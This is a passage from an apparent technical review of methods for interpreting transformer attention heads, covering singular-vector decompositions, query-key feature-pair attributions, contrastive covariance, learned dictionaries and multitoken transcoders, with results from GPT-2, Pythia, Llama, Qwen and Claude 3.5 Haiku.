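They then decomposed every matrix and gave each singular direction a mask, a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its singular value. They left the model's weights fixed and trained the masks to minimise

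$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term, the KL divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$, and is zero if they are identical. The second term penalises keeping directions. In the OV and MLP matrices, the researchers replaced what the masks removed with activity from a similar prompt that has a different answer, so that later layers still received realistic input. In the QK circuit, they scaled the directions down instead, because mixing in another prompt could create misleading attention scores.

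They tested three tasks. The first was IOI. The second was choosing "he" or "she" after text such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". The third was continuing "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits that make the second year later than the first. The table gives the share of directions that the masks removed across all heads and MLPs. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models make the same prediction.

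| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, full → masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not given | 0.33 |

The model keeps most of its behaviour on the pronoun task with about 3% of the directions. The learned masks also gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or a random set. On the later-year task, the masked model doesn't closely reproduce the original. The exact match was 0.33, which is hard to reconcile with Ahmad and colleagues' description of the effect as minimal there too. A changed prediction isn't necessarily wrong, though, because many years are correct in that task.

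The researchers then examined the QK circuit of head 9.6, a name mover. They calculated the score that each direction alone gives to the tokens of IOI prompts, and assigned roles to three directions:

| Direction | Mask | Proposed role | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | Detects the start of the text | The first token scores 20 to 25 times higher than later tokens |
| 7 | 0.64 | Separates people and things from actions | Entities average +3.5 and actions −4.4 |
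| 28 | 0.97 | Detects names | First mentions score about 4 to 5.7, and "the" and "of" less than 1 |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations, but directions 7 and 28 could just as well be two parts of one name-finding behaviour, because both favour names and the head adds their scores before the softmax. The line-width head, by contrast, has separate behaviours on different kinds of text. The label for direction 28 is also approximate, because "and" scores between 2.9 and 3.9, higher than some repeated names. The researchers suggest that one direction in name mover 10.0 favours the indirect object, but it does so in only 54–59% of cases.

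A clear role doesn't show that the model depends on the direction, either. One direction in head 9.1 gave its highest score to the relevant year in 91% of the later-year prompts, but its mask was almost zero.

The causal evidence comes from OV directions in the pronoun task. Some of these write a vector that raises the logits of "he" and "his", or of "she" and "her". The researchers replaced the activation of each of these directions with its average from prompts about the other gender. This switched 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". To reverse all predictions of both kinds, they had to amplify the directions' effects, which they did by a factor of five. The directions therefore influence the choice of pronoun but don't fully control it at their normal strength. The researchers didn't run a comparable test on the three QK directions in head 9.6.

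### When singular vectors match features

Both methods assume that singular directions are at least good candidates for features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when this assumption is justified. It takes the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* and adds an attention head that has to respond to chosen pairs of features. The features are known, so they can be compared directly with the singular vectors.

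The simplest version had 20 features in 10 dimensions. The head had to attend when feature $a$ was present in the query token and feature $b$ in the key token. After training, the QK circuit had one large singular value, with $a$ as its query-side direction and $b$ as its key-side direction. This happens because $W_{QK}b$ must have a large component along $a$ and small ones along the other features, which brings it close to the direction of $a$. In the same way, $W_{QK}^T a$ comes close to the direction of $b$. Applying $W_{QK}$ and then its transpose to $b$ therefore gives roughly a multiple of $b$, which is the defining property of a key-side singular vector.

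The features that mattered to the head also became perpendicular to all the others, which reduced interference when the network reconstructed its input. This helps explain how several features can match singular vectors at once. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to recognise 20 pairs, and all 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors.

Franco and colleagues also proved a result for fixed features and a single pair of interest. The match is exact if the features as a whole are isotropic, or spread evenly in all directions. Their formula guarantees a match within about 15 degrees if both sides depart from isotropy by 5%, but only within 52 degrees if both depart by 10%, though the actual error may be smaller. The proof also assumes a target attention pattern that one pair of directions can produce, so it doesn't show that real heads learn such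 patterns.

Alignment also depends on how often features occur. By default, each feature was present in about half of the tokens. When the researchers reduced this to about 4%, only two of four pairs aligned as expected, because the features in a pair rarely occurred together. Many features of real text are even rarer, although language models also train on far more data.

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare with its singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues tested the prediction that, if the two align, a few terms should account for a head's attention. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so they analysed the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. On a single prompt, they followed 12 heads from an IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, a small language model with public copies from throughout its training. As training progressed, the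 difference became concentrated in fewer terms, and by the end one to four were typically enough to reach the full difference. They also used a measure of concentration that includes the size of every term, so terms that cancel can't make it misleadingly low.

The concentration disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values the same, so it isn't just a result of a few singular values being much larger than the rest. But the rotation produces a different matrix, so this control doesn't test whether SVD is better than other ways of dividing the original one. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors might follow directions that many features share. They don't discuss how Pythia's rotary embeddings affect the decomposition.

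### Limits of singular directions

Singular directions must be perpendicular, but a head's features need not be. Suppose a head matches query feature $x_1$ with key feature $y_1$, and $x_2$ with $y_2$, equally strongly. The key features are perpendicular, but the query features have a cosine of 0.1. The SVD of $x_1y_1^T + x_2y_2^T$ then has one piece that pairs $x_1 + x_2$ with $y_1 + y_2$, and another that pairs $x_1 - x_2$ with $y_1 - y_2$. Each piece blends the two matches equally, so neither corresponds to a match the head makes. If the first match were three times as strong, all the singular directions would be within about 7 degrees of the features. When Franco and colleagues trained their toy model on several pairs, they gave every pair a different strength, which makes it easier for the singular directions to align with the features.

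If the query features were perpendicular as well, the two singular values would be equal and the decomposition would not be unique. The original pairs would be valid, and so would the blends or any other pairs produced by rotating both sides by the same angle. When singular values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions in this way. The plane they span is much more stable, so it makes sense to interpret directions with similar singular values as a group.

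A head with 64 dimensions also has at most 64 singular directions on its matching side, however many features it responds to. Franco and colleagues trained toy heads on more pairs of query and key features than the heads had dimensions. The most important pairs had their own singular directions, but the least important ones all shared the last direction. The head couldn't distinguish these pairs, and could match a query feature from one with a key feature from another. Franco and Crovella suggest that a head could recognise more than 64 things by using different combinations of directions, in which case the meaningful units would be the combinations rather than the individual directions. Other methods avoid the limit by allowing more rank-one pieces than dimensions.

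Finally, an SVD of the weights ignores which inputs occur. A singular value measures how strongly a head would respond to a given amount of input along a direction, even if that input is rare or never varies. For example, Ahmad and colleagues found that the largest singular value in the OV circuit of head 11.7 was 22, and that the corresponding direction favoured words such as "her" and "herself". But the direction's average activation was almost the same for prompts about men (0.755) and women (0.774), so it couldn't help the model choose a pronoun, and its mask was close to zero. In Pythia, the largest contributions to attention often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. Learning masks on a task helps identify the directions that matter, but it can't change the directions themselves.

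The augmented matrices have a related problem. A key bias adds the same amount to every source's score for a given destination, so it has no effect after the softmax. But it changes the augmented QK matrix and therefore its singular directions. Two heads that attend identically on every input can have different singular directions just because their key biases differ.

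## Explaining attention scores by pairs of query and key features

An attention head can't have more singular directions than dimensions, and those directions must be perpendicular. Researchers can avoid both limits by starting from features found in the residual stream, usually with an SAE, and calculating how much each pair of features adds to the attention score.

### From one score to a sum over pairs

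An SAE trained on the residual stream writes the vectors at the destination $q$ and the source $k$ as

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j d_j + b + e_k$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are its activations at the two positions. The bias $b$ is the same at every position, and the errors $e_q$ and $e_k$ are what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Substituting both lines into $s_{qk} = x_q^T W_{QK} x_k$ and multiplying out gives

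$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, d_i^T W_{QK} d_j + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^T W_{QK} b + \sum_j a'_j\, b^T W_{QK} d_j + b^T W_{QK} b + \epsilon_{qk}$$

where $\epsilon_{qk}$ collects every term that involves an error at either position. The terms add up exactly to the score. If the model normalises the vectors before the head reads them, the feature directions first have to go through a linear version of that step.

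The number $d_i^T W_{QK} d_j$ depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate it for any pair of features without running the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats these numbers as potentials. Multiplying a pair's potential by its two activations gives its contribution to the score. For example, a pair with a potential of 0.5 and activations of 4 and 3 adds 6. Even a pair with a much higher potential adds nothing if its features are never active together, one at the query token and the other at the key token. In models with rotary embeddings, the potential also varies with the distance between the tokens.

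A query feature combined with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every source's score, so it cancels in the softmax (apart from the effects of normalisation and position). A key feature combined with the query-side bias changes the score of any source where that feature is active, whatever the destination contains. If 50 features are active at each position, each attention score has 2,500 feature pairs, so researchers usually sort the terms by size and read the largest ones.

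### Why a score doesn't explain a pattern

Suppose a head can attend to two earlier positions, A and B, and two kinds of match contribute to its scaled scores. "Same name" adds 3 if the position contains the name represented in the query, and "is a name" adds 2 if it contains any name. Both positions contain names, but only A contains the one represented in the query.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Attention to A | Attention to B |
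|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both matches | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Without "is a name" | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Without "same name" | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Is a name" accounts for 40% of A's score, but removing it doesn't change the attention weights, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. A list of the largest terms in A's score would still include it.

Whether a term matters therefore depends on what else is in the text. If we add 100 tokens that aren't names and score 0, A gets 58% of the attention. Removing "is a name" now reduces this to 17%, because that match sets A apart from the 100 added tokens. A's score and its expansion into pairs are the same in both texts.

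The relative score that Franco and colleagues used in Pythia partly solves this problem. It subtracts the average score of the other sources from a source's own score. With only A and B present, "is a name" contributes 2 − 2 = 0 to A's relative score and "same name" contributes 3, which matches the results of removing each feature. But the average gives every other token equal weight, even a strong competitor. In the longer text, if B also scored 5, A's relative score would hardly change (from 4.98 to 4.95), while its attention would fall from 58% to 37%.

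In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found this kind of competition in GPT-2 small. They trained an SAE on the output of each head and tried to use pairs of input features to predict when the SAE's features would be active. Many of the SAE's features followed simple rules. For example, one feature in the first layer becomes active when "then" attends back to "If".

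Other features also depended on the absence of certain tokens. One of them responds to the ends of web addresses, where "com" attends back to "://". If "twitter" occurs in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. The score between "com" and "://" need not change, so expanding that score into pairs of features would not reveal the cause. To test this, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a distracting token to the start of texts that activated a first-layer feature. The feature's average activation fell as they added copies. Their figures for the share of features with such distractors range from over a quarter to a majority, but only 5–25% of the examples that fit a rule also contained its distractor.

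They also found features that count. One in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" has occurred several times. A head can do this by letting the repeated word compete with a fixed alternative, such as the first token of the text. If the word occurs $n$ times with score $s$, the first token scores 0 and everything else is negligible, the word's total share of attention is

$$\frac{n e^s}{n e^s + 1}$$

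With $s = 0$, one occurrence gets half the attention, and three occurrences together get three quarters. The same feature pair produces the same score at each occurrence, so the number of occurrences affects only the attention pattern, not the scores.

### Anthropic's QK attributions

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs showed how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Those graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, so they could show that information moved between two tokens but not why a head attended from one to the other.

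The researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream at each layer and drew edges between features in adjacent layers. Between distant layers, the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially, but between adjacent layers information passes through at most one head. The part of an edge that passes through attention is then a sum over heads. For a source feature $i$ at position $k$ and a target feature $j$ at position $q$, the head loading is

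$$a_i\, a_j\,(d_j^T W^h_{OV} d_i)\, A^h_{qk}$$

For the heads with the highest loadings on an edge, the researchers expanded the attention score at the edge's two positions into terms, which they call QK attributions, and sorted them by size. They then tested the explanation by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. In several tests, they changed the feature only where chosen heads compute their queries or keys.

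One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but this only shows that the model copied the name. The QK attributions indicate that the heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, about 3–10% of all heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

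In a similar prompt, the name is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary". Two kinds of match then contribute to the score for "Sue":

| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | Strong | Weak |
| **Query: name of an aunt or uncle** | Weak | Strong |

A single pair of directions couldn't produce this table. Each entry would be its row's number times its column's number, so two strong entries on the diagonal would make at least one off-diagonal entry strong too. The matching therefore has rank at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, because they saw several other interactions, including a general preference for names that comes from the query-side bias.

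The softmax problem applies here too. If the aunt-or-uncle features are equally active on the first "Mary", that match raises the scores for both names, and only the "token after 'Mary'" match raises the score for "Sue" above the score for "Mary". Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition for attention. They can calculate attributions, including negative ones, at every position, but have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

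The method did better on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the options were 1776, 1945 and 1865. Like the answer-selection head described earlier, the heads matched "correct answer" features with features for being about to answer. "Correct answer" features distinguish the options, unlike a match that all three share. The query-side bias also favoured correct answers, so these heads seem inclined to attend to them at all times. To test whether "correct answer" features control which answer the model gives, the researchers weakened them on the correct option and strengthened them on a wrong one. They report that this validated the mechanism.

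The explanation is incomplete, though, because it starts from a feature that already marks the right answer. Kamath and colleagues traced that feature partly to features for 1945 as the year the war ended, but they couldn't follow the computation further back because the inputs from other tokens were hidden in the SAE's error terms, which make the expansion exact but don't explain anything by themselves.

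Steering also supported an explanation of how the model finds opposites. When the model completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), a few heads carry information from "small" features to "large" features. Weakening the "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict "petit" or words with a similar meaning. Weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a related case in a model trained further to make its attention sparse. The strongest query features in one head responded to large quantities and words of opposition. The heads involved converted a representation of "large" into one of "small".

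### Heads that check whether two things agree

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does so. Instead, different heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was yellow than when it was red.

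The researchers call the heads that carry information in the yellow case concordance heads, and those that do so in the red case discordance heads. A yellow feature in the query and a banana feature in the key raise the score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads. A red feature in the query and a banana feature in the key have the reverse effect. Different heads attend to "banana" in the two prompts. The features they carry from it are mostly generic ones for nouns, which don't differ between the prompts in a way that would account for the answer. Concordance heads turn these noun features into a feature for plausible properties, while discordance heads turn them into one for discordant statements.

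On the yellow prompt, the researchers weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one head could reverse an answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads required stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check part of a claim, whereas one sign of disagreement can be enough to reject it.

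The same heads helped the model judge whether 18 + 5 = 23. In the query at "23", the important features represented numbers spaced 5 apart. Together with a "5" feature in the key, they raised the score in concordance heads. When the researchers replaced 5 with 6, the same query features lowered it. The model again didn't appear to compute the sum first.

The weights are also consistent with the idea that concordance heads attend when properties match and discordance heads attend when they don't. The potentials across feature pairs and the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ both tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues say they need more work to determine which properties these heads can check.

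### Complex matching with simple copying

In the banana example, the interesting part of the head is its matching side, and the information it carries is generic. Luger and colleagues found an even clearer separation between the two in an induction head from the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They call it a fuzzy induction head because it accepts looser matches than an exact repeat of a token.

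In a poem, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't occurred before. The strongest feature pair combined a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break as a literal induction head would, so the approximate matching happened entirely in the QK circuit. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another.

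The complexity of the head that suppresses attention within a set is also in how it matches queries with keys. To see how its weights make a country's name favour the foreign city, as it did in 98% of the five-city test sentences, Luger and colleagues collected query vectors for countries and key vectors for cities, and subtracted each group's average. They then measured the cosine between queries and keys, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average cosine of +0.17, so the head reverses their similarity.

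Subtracting the averages is appropriate here. The average key adds the same amount to a country's scores for all cities, so it doesn't affect how softmax divides attention among them. Subtracting the average query removes each city's average score across countries.

This head also shows how the softmax problem can hide the reason for a pattern. If the country's own four cities each score −3 and the foreign city scores 0, the foreign city gets 83% of the attention paid to the five cities. The negative terms in the other four cities' scores explain this, so the reason can't be found by examining the foreign city's score alone.

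In ordinary text, the token a head attends to may not show what the head is matching. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 87% of its attention to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The largest term in the score paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambian feature at the position of "a".

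When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 8%, and with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, to 10%. The median for 51 other African countries was 27%. This fits the idea that the head suppresses attention between places that belong together, but the median is so far below the 87% for Ivory Coast that something more specific to Ivory Coast seems to contribute too. The pair of Ivory Coast and Zambia also raised the score, so suppression alone doesn't explain this example.

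### Comparing matched and mismatched keys

QK attributions require an SAE, which may not have a feature for the property a head uses. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs neither an SAE nor any training. The researcher picks a property and compares cases where the query and key agree on it with cases where they don't.

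For each query $\mathbf{q}$, the researcher takes a matched key $\mathbf{k}^+$, which has the same value of the property, and a mismatched key $\mathbf{k}^-$, which has a different one. Everything else about the two keys should be the same, at least on average. The method multiplies each query by each key as an outer product, averages the results over many examples, and subtracts:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\,(\mathbf{k}^+)^T\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\,(\mathbf{k}^-)^T\big]$$

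Interactions unrelated to the chosen property are the same in both averages, so they cancel. An SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives pairs of directions in query space and key space. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares estimates the property's rank, which is the number of dimensions the head uses to match it. This differs from the SVD of a head's weights because $\Delta C$ also depends on the chosen examples.

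Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task with known answers. A single attention head received 16 items, each with two hidden properties and a label. A separate vector carried the two properties of one item, and the head had to find that item and report its label. The researchers gave the properties between 2 and 12 dimensions each and trained heads with 8 or 16 dimensions.

The method recovered the rank of each property as long as the two together fitted within the head's dimensions. To test the subspaces it found, the researchers took the key for the correct item and the key for a random alternative, and swapped the parts that lay in those subspaces. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention to the alternative, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect. This test measures the attention pattern itself, so it avoids the softmax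 problem.

The method failed to recover the ranks when the properties needed more dimensions than the head had. The head then put both properties in superposition, and parts of one interacted with parts of the other. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax makes this compression possible because it can pick out the highest score despite some interference. They don't know how often this happens in real models.

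They then applied the method to two language models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In Llama, they studied filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They wrote 2,000 prompts and chose the three heads that most favoured the requested items. $\Delta C$ had rank 1 for each of fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, which together gave a five-dimensional subspace. Swapping this part of the keys between two items, such as a fruit and an animal, moved attention from one to the other far more than swapping a random five-dimensional part. But it didn't move all of the attention, so the heads must also use other information.

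The researchers also studied how the model tracks which object is in which box. Their prompts place nine objects in nine boxes and then ask where one object is. Earlier work had shown that models use both the order of the object-box pairs and the identity of the object. In nine heads that often attended to the correct box, order usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and identity took up 9 or 10. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues repeated the category and object interventions in Qwen.

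Separating order from identity is harder here than in the artificial task, because the correct box matches the question in both. For the order comparison, Lee and colleagues asked about the same object in every prompt and shuffled the order of the pairs. For identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the object being asked about, both in the statement that places it in a box and in the question. They then compared the keys for that box in the two versions, where the box and its place in the order are the same and only the object differs. The order comparison could still pick up some of the identity signal, because the correct box always holds the same object, but they tested the resulting subspace on questions about other objects. The larger effect of swapping both parts suggests that the two subspaces are at least partly distinct.

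The subspaces can also be used to divide up a score. The researchers split each query into a part in the order subspace, a part in the identity subspace, and a remainder. The dot products of these parts with the key add up to the score. If the subspaces overlap, the overlap is counted as part of whichever one the researchers remove first. In one example, the head relied more on identity than on order, but the two left a considerable part of the score unexplained. The order part also favoured one wrong box and the identity part favoured another, which the final attention pattern could easily have hidden.

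The method's results still depend partly on the arbitrary choice of a head's channels. If we multiply the queries by an invertible matrix $M$ and the keys by $(M^{-1})^T$, $\Delta C$ becomes $M\,\Delta C\,M^{-1}$. This preserves its exact rank but can change its singular values, and therefore how many are needed to reach 99%. It can also change which part of a key is perpendicular to the subspace and so stays in place during a swap. The rotary embeddings in Llama and Qwen limit the choice of $M$ but don't eliminate it.

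### Learning the pairs from attention patterns

A researcher using contrastive covariance has to know which property to look for. Learning query and key features directly from a head's attention avoids this requirement. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) tried this on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*.

Wynroe and Sharkey pointed out that much of the variation in attention scores is irrelevant. If a token's score is far below the highest one, its attention stays close to zero whether the score rises or falls a little. A dictionary trained to reconstruct queries and keys would waste capacity on such differences, so they instead trained two dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention patterns of all 12 heads in a layer. Both read from the residual stream and had 2,400 features. The training also combined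 the learned keys with the model's real queries, and the learned queries with its real keys. This prevented the dictionaries from settling on an arbitrary rotation of the head's space that leaves the scores unchanged.

With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, there are about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head. The combinations with the highest potentials aren't necessarily the most important, because a head may place two features close together precisely because they never occur in a way that would cause confusion. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore learned a mask $m^h_{ij}$ for each combination and calculated the score as

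$$s^h_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\, m^h_{ij} P^h_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are now activations from the query and key dictionaries and $P^h_{ij}$ is the potential of the pair in head $h$. They trained the mask to keep the attention patterns accurate while removing as many combinations as possible.

Only 25,000 to 51,000 combinations remained in each layer, less than 0.1% of the total. The percentage is this low partly because 80–95% of the features had become inactive during training. In layer 6, for example, only 157 query features and 256 key features were still in use. Wynroe and Sharkey say the mask removed about 80–90% of the combinations among the features still in use.

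Replacing the real attention patterns with the reconstructed ones preserved almost all of the model's performance, compared with removing the patterns. That comparison is fairly lenient, because removing the patterns did less harm than removing other components.

Some of the pairs made sense. In the name mover head 10.0 and the negative name mover head 10.7, the most active pair involved a key feature for names. One query feature that matched it responded to prepositions and conjunctions, and another to titles that usually come before a name. Copying names may therefore involve several tasks that require finding a name for different reasons. A different query feature was active on a large share of tokens and matched the first token of the text. Idle heads often attend to that token, so this feature may switch heads off.

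Many other features and pairs were "extremely opaque", and the features were active more often than is usual for an SAE. Wynroe and Sharkey consider their dictionaries poorly trained and their results preliminary. The method also has to start with every possible combination, which could become impractical in larger models.

QK diagonalization, an approach that Jermyn and colleagues described in 2025, avoids the large table of combinations. Each query feature can interact with only one key feature, so the score is

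$$s_{qk} \approx \sum_i f_i(q)\, g_i(k)$$

where $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the activations of the two features in pair $i$. An SVD of $W_{QK}$ has the same form, but diagonalization allows more pairs than the head has dimensions and penalises using many at once. Like Wynroe and Sharkey, the researchers trained the features to reproduce the attention pattern after the softmax.

The researchers struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately with far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reproduced patterns, however many features were available. When the researchers trained on one head, the other features were mostly inactive. When they trained on several heads together, the extra features tended to cancel out, half raising scores and half lowering them. The induction features were often easy to interpret.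 Some matched surnames, some matched syllables starting with C or K, and others matched words for directions.

Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of rank-one pairs may not be enough to describe how attention patterns form. They therefore turned to higher-rank features, in which each side of a match is a vector instead of a single number. To match a name with the same name, a head might need one rank-one pair for "Mary" and "Mary", another for "John" and "John", and so on for every name. A single higher-rank feature could represent the whole "same name" rule by comparing the part of the query that identifies a name with the same part of the key. The rank-one results were early, and the researchers asked readers to treat them like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

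### Who defines a feature

These methods can describe the same head with different features because each chooses features differently. QK attributions use features from an SAE trained to reconstruct the residual stream, so a direction that matters a great deal to one head but varies little may end up in the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE may also use several features for a property that the head treats as one. Friedman and colleagues doubt that features from an ordinary SAE are the best unit for describing attention rules. They suggest training SAEs on queries and keys instead, or learning the input features together with the head's output features.

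In contrastive covariance, the researcher defines the feature by choosing which keys match. A head that attends to food in general would also give more attention to fruit than to vehicles, so a comparison based on fruit could produce a "fruit" direction. Swapping that direction between an apple and a car would move attention, but wouldn't show whether the head distinguishes fruit from other food. In Lee and colleagues' plot of 13 categories in Llama, the keys for food, liquids and fruit lay close together.

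The artificial task shows that this can matter even when the method works perfectly. Lee and colleagues defined two properties, each with several dimensions, and the method recovered both. But when they examined how the properties interacted inside the head, the head had divided them further into independent components. They conclude that a property as humans define it may not be the unit the model uses.

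Learned dictionaries depend less on the researcher's choices, but their features still depend on the training objective. A penalty on active features leads to descriptions with few parts, and a rank-one dictionary has to divide a general rule into many specific ones. Lee and colleagues raise another difficulty, which applies to any method that finds components without supervision. Two components may both make a head attend to the same token, and examples of where the head attends would then not be enough to tell them apart.

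The model's weights provide a more objective criterion for whether two key features are the same, at least for one head. If both features produce the same score with every query that occurs, the head can't distinguish them when computing attention scores, even if an SAE or a researcher labels them differently. By this criterion, many features for relevant content are nearly the same in the answer-selection head. The head's value weights may still treat them differently, so features with the same effect on where the head attends can change what information it carries.

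## Value features and the attention patterns that carry them

The value part of an attention head is easier to analyse than the query-key part because it has no softmax. With the attention weights held fixed, the rest of the head is a linear map, the OV circuit, which researchers can split into value features.

### Splitting the OV circuit

We can write the OV circuit as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a direction $r_i$ that reads and a direction $w_i$ that writes:

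$$W_{OV} = \sum_i w_i r_i^T, \qquad o_q = \sum_i w_i \sum_k A_{qk}\,(r_i^T x_k)$$

Each piece is a candidate value feature. It reads one number from every source, averages them using the attention weights, and writes the result along $w_i$. If a head attends equally to two sources where a piece reads 6 and 2, the destination receives 4 units of $w_i$. It would receive the same amount if the piece read 8 and 0, so later layers can't recover from this piece alone where the content came from.

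A rule like "keep … in mind" needs only one piece, which reads "keep" and writes a direction that raises the logit of "mind". A copying head needs many pieces, because with only one, its outputs for different names would all lie along one line. That might be enough to tell two names apart by sign, but not to copy hundreds. A head with 64 dimensions could give 64 names a perpendicular direction each, or fit in more names with some interference. We therefore can't tell how many things a head copies from the rank of its OV circuit.

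The weights don't always determine how to divide the circuit into features. If a head copies everything in a 64-dimensional subspace unchanged, any 64 perpendicular directions in that subspace describe the copying equally well. One solution is to use features found by an SAE or a similar dictionary. For a given source and destination position, Luger and colleagues write a head's output as a sum of terms, each pairing a value feature at the source with an output feature at the destination. In the fuzzy induction head that matched "gleam" with "dream", the largest term connected "current token is a line break" to "say a line break".

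A value feature can also span several heads, because the division of OV circuits between heads with the same attention pattern is arbitrary. It can make more sense to describe a value feature by what it reads, what it writes and the attention pattern that carries it, which can draw on several heads.

### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues built a network on this idea as part of their preliminary work in April 2025. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict a component's output from its input, whereas an SAE reproduces the activations it receives. A multitoken transcoder does this for an attention layer and takes a whole text as input. It has three steps:

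1. At each source position $k$, an encoder like that of an SAE computes an activation $f_i(k)$ for every feature.
2. Each feature has a list of head loadings $m_{hi}$, which mix the attention patterns of the real heads into a pattern for that feature. The transcoder uses this pattern to move the activations to their destinations.
3. At each destination $q$, a decoder multiplies what arrives by the feature's output direction $d_i$ and adds up the results.

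Leaving out bias terms, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_i d_i \sum_k \Big(m_{0i}\, I_{qk} + \sum_h m_{hi} A^h_{qk}\Big) f_i(k)$$

The identity pattern $I$ leaves an activation at its own position. Suppose a feature has a loading of 0.6 on a head that gives a certain source 90% of its attention, and a loading of 0.4 on a head that gives the same source 40%. The feature's pattern then gives that source 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Loadings can be negative, so a feature can subtract one pattern from another. Since the transcoder uses the patterns $A^h$ from the original model, it can't explain why the heads attend where they do.

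Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty on the activations. A second, much smaller penalty prevents features from becoming permanently inactive. The target can be the attention layer's output or the whole residual stream after the layer, including what the MLP adds. When the target was the residual stream, many features used only the identity pattern and so behaved like MLP features. Far fewer did this when the target was the attention output, but some did, which suggests that heads also do some purely local computation.

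Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many of the features had attention patterns that were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to reverse, and its output changed from positive to negative at the reversal. A common type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it. The team doesn't know what these features are for, but suggests they could detect changes between tokens, much as an edge detector finds changes in an image.

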